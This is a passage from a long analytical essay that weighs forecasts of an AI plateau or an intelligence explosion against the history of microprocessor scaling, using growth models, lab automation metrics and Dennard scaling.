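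The panel expects a change of method, although Constantin's headline could easily be read as forecasting a plateau. The panel's final takeaway is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The same institute's annual survey of the field, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), states that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. The two publications disagree less than they seem to, because capability can rise quickly even while one source of improvement yields less.

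The panel's other much-quoted finding is that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* took a similar view in mid-2026, finding that, with a few exceptions, AI had made very little clear difference to the world at large. Even Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had grown from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion, was equal to only 0.037% of the global economy.

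On the other side, Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) maintains that growth in AI revenue has more than kept pace with growth in investment. This is a claim about rates, while the panel's is about levels, and both can be true. If revenue triples from $20 billion to $60 billion while investment doubles from $400 billion to $800 billion, revenue is growing faster and the gap has still widened from $380 billion to $740 billion. (These are made-up figures, but the real spending is on a similar scale. Understanding AI puts the capital expenditure of five technology companies at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and four of the five now spend more than their operations bring in.)

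Investors who lose patience with poor returns could stop paying for the next model, though poor returns are not evidence of whether that model would be better. The resulting plateau would come from a lack of funding rather than any fault in the technique, and it would affect every method that needs large amounts of compute.

### Earlier plateau calls

People have been announcing a plateau since before ChatGPT. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Bill Gates declared the start of the age of AI in spring 2023, but that October he told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He added that people at OpenAI disagreed and that he might be wrong.

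The best-sourced reports came in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

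These reports were about pretraining, and according to some of them, developers were already turning to reasoning models. On 20 December OpenAI announced one called o3. In the company's own test it solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had managed about 2%. The November reports were accurate about pretraining, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole was wrong within six weeks.

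OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and it did worse in mathematics than smaller reasoning models. Critics took this as confirmation that making models bigger was no longer worthwhile. OpenAI seemed to partly agree, since it announced within weeks that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. Whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what scaling laws predict is a separate question. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

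GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, had a worse reception because people expected more of it. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over the next month many programmers concluded that AI agents had become good enough to trust with real work.

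In *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Twyman recounts that the podcaster Rob Wiblin judged early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then publicly withdrew that judgement about two months later and named Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakthrough he had missed. Twyman also recalls that Karpathy was dismissive of AI agents in October 2025 and astonished by them in December. This account is second-hand, but it shows how quickly well-informed people changed their minds in both directions.

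Most of these predictions of a plateau began with a sound observation about one model or one stage of training. They failed because developers had something else to try, or because the next model was better than the disappointing one. Their failure is a good reason to be wary of drawing conclusions from a single release. It is much weaker evidence that progress will never level off, because early predictions of a plateau also fail for technologies that eventually reach one.

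### The sceptics' reply on benchmarks

LeCun and Marcus can object that this record doesn't test their claims. Neither said that models would stop passing exams. LeCun wants a machine that learns how the world works as efficiently as a young animal does, and he often says that no present system matches a house cat. Marcus wants one that people can rely on in unfamiliar cases. Benchmark scores don't settle whether a system can do either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks, even as it describes rapid improvement in 2025.

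Marcus has the better claim to consistency, because he wrote his tests down in advance. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not reach human-level generality by 2029, and proposed five tasks to decide it. They included following the plot of a film, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has since advanced fastest in the area that includes the proof task. The cooking task depends on robotics, where LeCun's objection is strongest.

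Marcus's view of method is harder to test. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they do better when they can write and run computer code, a symbolic tool. He is partly right. But if a language model that uses a calculator counts as a new kind of system, nearly any future success could count as a win for the sceptics, and the prediction that "present methods" will level off loses most of its content. A forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date avoids this problem, and Marcus has made one in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet covers ten tasks, including writing long, bug-free programs and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027.

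## The case that AI will improve much faster than chips did

Some people inside the AI companies expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. If they are right, AI will improve faster than microprocessors did, because microprocessors could not do the research that led to better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that he has also called for coordinated slowdowns to allow more time for safety measures.

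In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people by the end of the year. The policy writer Dean Ball makes a less specific forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He expects automation to raise the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

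The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a 2026 research note, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists a range of definitions. The loosest counts any feedback at all, and by that definition computers have been improving themselves for decades. Stricter ones require growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people.

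### Computers that design computers

Engineers laid out the Intel 4004 by hand. Nobody could lay out 92 billion transistors that way, so engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay by Magnus Vinding, credits Naam with an early argument that machines improving machines would be a less radical change than it sounds, since people already use their latest technology to build the next. Help from computers never sped up Moore's law, and chipmakers still needed more and more researchers to sustain it.

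William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect an intelligence explosion, give an even more ordinary example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, went on sale in 1959 and saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers worked at Xerox, so the copier slightly sped up the development of better copiers, but this feedback died out almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that most inventions give researchers at best a one-off boost.

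Unlike chip-design software, AI could replace researchers. The software handles layout and simulation, while engineers decide what to build and which ideas to try. If AI could do that part too, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people. Improvements in AI can also be deployed sooner, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a better chip design has to wait for a factory.

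### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. They combine two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year: GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing capacity available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

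If human research effort is counted as 1 and AI matches it in a certain year, AI's contribution a year earlier was 0.04, which hardly anyone would notice in a total of 1.04. The total reaches 2 in the year of parity and about 26 a year later. People who accept the argument therefore aren't reassured by how little AI contributes to research at first.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. At those rates, AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort would double only about 80 times as often.

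The argument is weakest on whether AI will reach parity. The 25-fold figure refers to copies of a model that can already do the research, and many copies of one that can't may contribute little. If AI does reach parity, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, so they accept much of Mukunda's argument about slow feedback.

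### A model of the loop

Twenty-five times the effort will bring less than 25 times the progress. Economists estimate how much less with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, works through the model's consequences for AI.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling $A$ halves the compute needed for a given level of performance. Let $S$ be research effort. The model makes the growth rate of efficiency

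$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $\dot A$ is the increase in $A$ per unit of time and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Jones assumed that it is at most 1, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

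Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute $C$ that runs it multiplied by its efficiency, so $S = CA$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

With compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

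If, for illustration, $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.3$ and the first doubling takes a year, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23, with each doubling. The second doubling takes 0.81 years, the third takes 0.66, and the first ten, a thousandfold gain, take 4.7 years in total. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite after 5.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen. An infinity in a model is a sign that the model leaves out something, such as a physical limit, that must slow the growth first.

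If ideas get harder to find more quickly, with $\beta = 0.9$, the growth rate falls by the same factor with each doubling. The second doubling takes 1.23 years, and ten doublings take 30 years. The feedback loop weakens, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold over that period without any extra compute. This is much closer to the microprocessor's history than to an explosion or a plateau.

When growth is steady, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of several kinds of software in which this ratio is generally above one. Given the uncertainty, they estimate a roughly even chance that an AI-driven software loop would accelerate.

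### When experiments need scarce compute

The model can also include Erdil's objection that automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how strongly output responds to that input.

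Suppose, then, that research effort depends on labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ as

$$S = L^{1/3} E^{2/3}$$

If $E$ is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to $A$, effort grows only as $A^{1/3}$. In the accelerating example, the exponent on the growth rate drops from $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ to $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. Each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 14 years instead of 4.7. If labour can't substitute for compute at all, extra AI researchers don't increase effort without more chips, and ten doublings take 30 years.

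A good reply is that a more efficient algorithm also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If experimental capacity grows as fast as $A$, the original exponent applies again and growth accelerates. But this works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Erdil doubts that they are, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that supports him. The one study they cite that tried to measure how well labour substitutes for experimental compute was inconclusive.

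### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct published measure of how much AI research AI now does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates work on Epoch AI's scale. AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

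Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

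The rise is steep, but it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic's research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would speed up by a factor of $1/0.74$, or 1.35, by Amdahl's law. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater AI participation in research isn't enough to demonstrate a self-improving process, because the gains from each round must also add to the capacity for the next.

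OpenAI's spending on AI for research has risen sharply. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Companies presumably wouldn't spend this much without getting something in return, but spending is an input, and the growth model requires a measure of output.

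Estimates of the productivity gain from AI vary widely. Anthropic staff put their own gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, at about fourfold, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The review also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research will accelerate substantially before AI has automated all of it.

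Anthropic has also compared how well Claude and human researchers choose what to do next in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This matters more to the argument than lines of code do, because deciding what to try is the part of research that chip-design software left to people.

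METR ran a more controlled test with the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If the robots can't reach higher, adding more of them empties the lower branches sooner and then achieves very little.

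### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to put the evidence into one calculation. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first number is the familiar return to research. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

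They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Judging by past models, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI. For progress to sustain itself at this pace, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

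Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the observed gain is about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it is getting stronger.

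The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. One estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If it grows tenfold rather than threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But compute for coding agents has surged recently, so research effort has probably grown faster than threefold, which lowers the return and raises the threshold. In the METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

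Even if the condition were met, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but further progress would then depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also think AI could get much better at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, including improving algorithms, without getting better at most other work. In that case, AI research would speed up, but the rest of the economy might hardly change.

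### Naam's objections

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same economic model but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation above suggests a shortfall of less than twofold, with research effort rising 9% per ECI point when the loop needs 15%. Much depends on how much AI helps researchers. Naam points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the gain is 1.6-fold rather than the fourfold used above, research effort rises by only 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the loop needs.

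The number of experiments is a crude measure, though. Researchers may have used the extra tokens to design better experiments or analyse them more carefully, which wouldn't raise the count. They may also have lacked the chips to run more experiments. That would support Naam's conclusion, but the obstacle would be a shortage of compute, which would ease as companies bought more chips.

In a second essay, Naam addresses the hope that millions of AIs could do research at once. The example that seems to support this best is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which the company attributed to around 10,000 agents working together. Naam replies that this number is only the size of the team, and that what matters is how much each additional agent contributed. He accepts that parallel agents get through many separate problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink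 very quickly and may stop altogether.

This is a dispute about $\lambda$. According to Naam, a well-known model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.4. That is higher than Jones allowed, and it means that each researcher achieves more as the number of researchers grows. Naam thinks the evidence on larger teams fits a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small gain, or a flatter one. With logarithmic returns, the loop fades whatever its starting speed, as long as each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before.

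Naam's evidence comes mostly from running more copies of one model, but a real loop would also make the models better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company could often gain more from fewer, smarter AI researchers than from more researchers of the same ability. They mention the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. The game illustrates Naam's point that adding more minds helps little on a hard problem, but it also shows how much a better mind can help. If AI research produces better minds, the weak returns to running more copies matter less.

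Cunningham and colleagues also note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over the past two years may understate AI's current effect on research. Naam accepts that the numbers may change and that he could be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been. He also expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published both essays and is agnostic about the dispute, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly even without an explosion.

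### Decades of progress in a few years

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, applied the argument to chips in 1985, in a model that Ord retells. Suppose computing speed is doubling every two years when AI researchers take over the work of improving it. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model is infinite.

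Ord's main addition is to ask how short one round of the loop can be. A new way of printing chips takes decades to develop and a better method of pretraining takes months, while software that helps a model use its tools might take seconds. He thinks it very unlikely that AI could shrink all of these times towards zero. Once the time per round reaches its minimum, the growth rate stops rising. Growth is then exponential at a fast but steady rate, and later levels off as it nears some ceiling.

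The minimum time per round makes an enormous difference. Chips have gone through about 25 doublings in 53 years. In Solomonoff's model, with a floor under the time for each doubling, 25 doublings would take:

| Shortest possible time for a doubling | Years for 25 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | Just under 4 |
| 3 months | 9 |
| 1 year | 26 |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 50 |

If each round of improvement needs a new generation of chips, it seems plausible that a round would take at least a year, and AI would then follow something like the microprocessor's path at about double speed. A loop that runs only through software could be much faster. Ord adds that even a constant speed-up would be disruptive, because if AI made research ten times faster, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

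On this view, AI could make decades' worth of progress in much less time. Faster progress would also reach its limits sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, or a little over four years at one doubling every three months. They expect the ultimate limit to lie well beyond the human brain, but accept that the software loop must eventually plateau. Ord thinks it could stop much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

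## What kept computing hardware improving for fifty years

The microprocessor is the best historical evidence that a crude technology can improve for decades. Its transistor counts grew steadily, but the way those transistors improved performance changed in the early 2000s. Until then, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so most programs sped up whenever their users bought a new computer. After that, clock speeds stalled, and engineers had to find other ways to turn more transistors into performance.

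### Why smaller transistors ran faster

A MOS transistor is a switch with an electrode, called the gate, and a thin layer of insulator between the gate and the silicon beneath. A high enough voltage on the gate turns the switch on by letting current flow through the silicon. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out how to shrink this device and keep it working. They divided every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor $\kappa$, divided the voltages by $\kappa$, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $\kappa$.

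The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, because voltage and distance shrink together. The current $I$ falls by a factor of $\kappa$, and so does the capacitance $C$, the amount of charge the gate needs per volt. The time a transistor takes to switch and the power it uses therefore change as follows:

$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{CV}{I} \;\to\; \frac{(1/\kappa)(1/\kappa)}{1/\kappa} = \frac{1}{\kappa}, \qquad \text{power} = VI \;\to\; \frac{1}{\kappa^2}$$

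The area of the transistor also falls by $\kappa^2$, so the power used per square millimetre doesn't change. If $\kappa$ is 1.4, roughly the shrink from one generation of chips to the next, twice as many transistors fit in the same space and each one switches 40% faster, but the chip gives off no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The IBM team tested it with $\kappa = 5$, shrinking the insulator from 1,000 to 200 ångströms. The small transistors ran at a fifth of the voltage and current and behaved almost exactly like the large ones.

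Chipmakers followed these rules only loosely. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features on a chip shrank to a quarter of their size. They could do this because they switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that cut a processor's power about tenfold. They started lowering the voltage in step with feature size only after this period.

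They also raised clock speeds by more than smaller transistors alone would have allowed. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), clock frequency and transistor count each rose 200-fold between Intel's 386 of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003, and performance rose 1,000-fold. The transistors' channels became only 11 times shorter, which under Dennard's rules would make them about 11 times faster. Much of the remaining 18-fold gain came from dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock tick. The faster clocks also produced more heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area rose about 30-fold over the period they studied, whereas ideal scaling would have kept it constant.

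### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor never switches off completely. The current that leaks through falls exponentially as the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, rises. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts the leakage a hundredfold. By the same arithmetic, halving a threshold of 320 millivolts would increase the leakage a hundredfold. How sharply the current cuts off depends on temperature, which doesn't fall when the transistor shrinks.

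Dennard and colleagues had pointed this out in 1974. Leakage mattered little while threshold voltages were high, but by the early 2000s it accounted for a substantial part of a chip's power use, and designers could no longer lower the threshold. They also had to stop lowering the supply voltage, because a transistor is slow when its supply voltage is too close to its threshold.

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to the number of transistors, their capacitance, the square of the voltage and the clock frequency. If the voltage stays fixed, $\kappa$ is 1.4 and clock speed still rises by 40%, each generation gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. Holding the clock speed constant reduces the increase to 40%, which is still a problem but more manageable.

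Clock speeds reached a practical limit of about 4 gigahertz. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes Intel's 2004 cancellation of two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, to this "power wall". The same paper dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006, while *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates it to 2005. The exact year depends on whether it is judged by voltage, heat or performance.

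Engineers had predicted the limit. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, which concluded that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004. The forecast was very accurate. According to the comment, it was much less certain whether anyone would find a way around the problem.

The rates below show the effect on performance. They come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a textbook chapter by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who shared the 2017 Turing Award for their work on processor design. The doubling times are calculated from these rates.

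| Period | Growth in single-processor performance per year | Years to double | Growth in clock rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 | Under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 | Almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 | Under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Over 6 | Under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 | Under 2% |

Even the fastest period depended on new techniques. Hennessy and Patterson credit the acceleration after 1986 to new ways of organising processors, especially designs with simpler instructions that the hardware could carry out quickly. They also warn that single-processor speed has been harder to measure since 2007, because the fastest results come from tests in which software can divide the work among several processors. The last row covers only a few years.

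Still, the loss is large. If performance had kept growing at 52% a year from 2003 to 2018, it would have risen about 530-fold, but at the rates in the table it rose about ninefold. Someone who extrapolated in 2003 from 17 years of excellent data would have overestimated single-processor speed in 2018 by a factor of nearly 60.

### Other ways to use more transistors

*General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) reports that until the end of the 1990s, a microprocessor typically had a single core, the part that carries out a program's instructions. Designers used each generation's extra transistors to make that core more elaborate, with modest returns. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, cites a rule of thumb that a core with twice as many transistors runs only about 41% faster.

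Two ordinary cores can do up to twice the work of one, so after 2005 chipmakers put several on each chip. This also saved energy, because a core that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, and the energy of each operation falls with the square of the voltage. Two cores at half speed can therefore match one at full speed and use less power. But programmers have to divide the work among the cores, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup when part of the work can't be divided. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores make it only 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores will make it ten times faster.

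The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more cores often take on bigger problems. Suppose one core spends a tenth of its time on sequential work and the rest processing a set of images, which can be divided among cores. In the same time, 64 cores can do the sequential work and process 64 times as many images, which is about 58 times as much work in total. Amdahl's calculation applies to someone who wants an old program to run faster, while Gustafson's applies to someone with an unlimited supply of data.

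Graphics processors suit work that can be split up, because they perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Drawing a picture requires this, and so does a neural network, which mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. AI therefore benefited far more than spreadsheets did from the new direction in chip design. This is a reason for caution in using the chip's history as a precedent, since improvement continued after 2005 for people whose work could be split up but nearly stopped for everyone else.

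Specialised chips go further in the same direction. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which the company has used since 2015, has a grid of 256 by 256 units that multiply and add in every clock cycle. On six typical tasks from Google's data centres, the first version ran neural networks 29 times faster than an ordinary processor of the time, and did more than 80 times as much work per unit of energy. Part of this gain came from using 8-bit numbers, where general-purpose chips use 32 or 64 bits. Designers have since gone down to 4 bits for some purposes, but they can't keep halving the number for long, so even a large gain from specialisation may not be repeatable.

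The transistors changed as well. As the insulator under the gate got thinner, current began to leak through it, so in 2007 Intel replaced the usual silicon dioxide with a hafnium-based material that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. In 2012 it began selling processors whose channels stood up from the silicon as fins, with the gate wrapped around three sides to shut off the current better. Memory makers also began stacking chips, with vertical connections running through them, and AI processors now have these stacks beside them to supply data quickly.

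Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law couldn't have lasted many decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise have melted. The argument is convincing for the first thirty years. But transistor counts kept rising for another twenty, because designers stopped increasing clock speeds and learned to switch off idle parts of a chip.

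Moore's law itself has slowed, though this is easy to miss because larger chips inflate transistor counts. Zhang prefers to count transistors per unit of area, and he puts the doubling time of this density at more than three years by 2022. The Intel 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres and the main chip of the RTX 5090 measures 750, so about six of the 25 doublings in transistor count between them came from larger chips. Density doubled about 19 times, or once every 2.8 years on average.

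### Technology jumping

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argue that each technique follows an S-curve, and that computing kept growing exponentially because companies switched to a new technique whenever the old one reached diminishing returns. Dennard scaling was one such curve and multicore chips were the next. Denning and Lewis also cite Kurzweil's chart of computing speed since 1900, which spans five families of technology. Speed rose by a factor of about $10^{14}$ over the twentieth century, doubling roughly every two years, although Moore's law applied only to the last of the five.

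Denning and Lewis think growth also has to continue at two levels above the chip. Faster processors are of little use in a computer with slow memory, so engineers have to remove bottlenecks throughout the system. And each generation of computers has to find enough buyers to pay for the next. They think growth at all three levels has to be exponential, or the slowest will hold back the rest.

Jumping to new techniques explains how growth can outlast any one of them, but not how fast growth will be. Suppose each technique improves performance 30-fold before it levels off. Performance then grows by about 41% a year if a new technique takes over every 10 years, and by about 19% if one takes over every 20. Growth stays at a steady exponential rate only if each new technique arrives on time and offers as large a gain as the last, which didn't happen for single processors.

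The pattern is also easier to see in hindsight. A chart of the fastest machine in each period leaves out the techniques that failed, and once a replacement has succeeded, it looks like the natural next step. The forecasts of leakage show that engineers in 1995 could predict fairly well when a technique would stop improving, but couldn't be sure what would replace it.

Denning and Lewis themselves give a reason not to apply the lesson to every technology. A car that travelled 1,600 miles on a gallon of fuel would be only about six doublings better than the most efficient cars they had in mind, yet nobody knows how to build one. Chips could go through so many doublings because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that still do the same job when made smaller, whereas a smaller engine can't move the same car as well. Anyone who expects AI to improve as chips did has to show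 that AI has comparable room for improvement, since it isn't enough that technologies tend to replace one another.

### Factories and roadmaps

Each new generation of chips also needed more expensive factories. Under Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. If that had held exactly from 1971 to 2025, the newest factory would have cost more than 10,000 times as much as the first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twice every four years, so each transistor could still get cheaper, provided the market kept growing and factories sold enough chips to recover their costs.

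The number of companies able to make the most advanced logic chips fell from 19 to four over about 15 years, according to Hennessy and Patterson. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in 2018.

The companies that kept competing worked towards a common schedule. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that Dennard's rules "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry", with a new generation about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and about every two years after that. The industry then published formal plans as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. A chipmaker can't introduce a smaller transistor on its own, because it needs new machines to print the patterns, purer chemicals and better design software from separate suppliers, who must start work years ahead. With a shared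 target date, they all knew what to have ready and when, and each chipmaker knew what its rivals would probably be selling by then.

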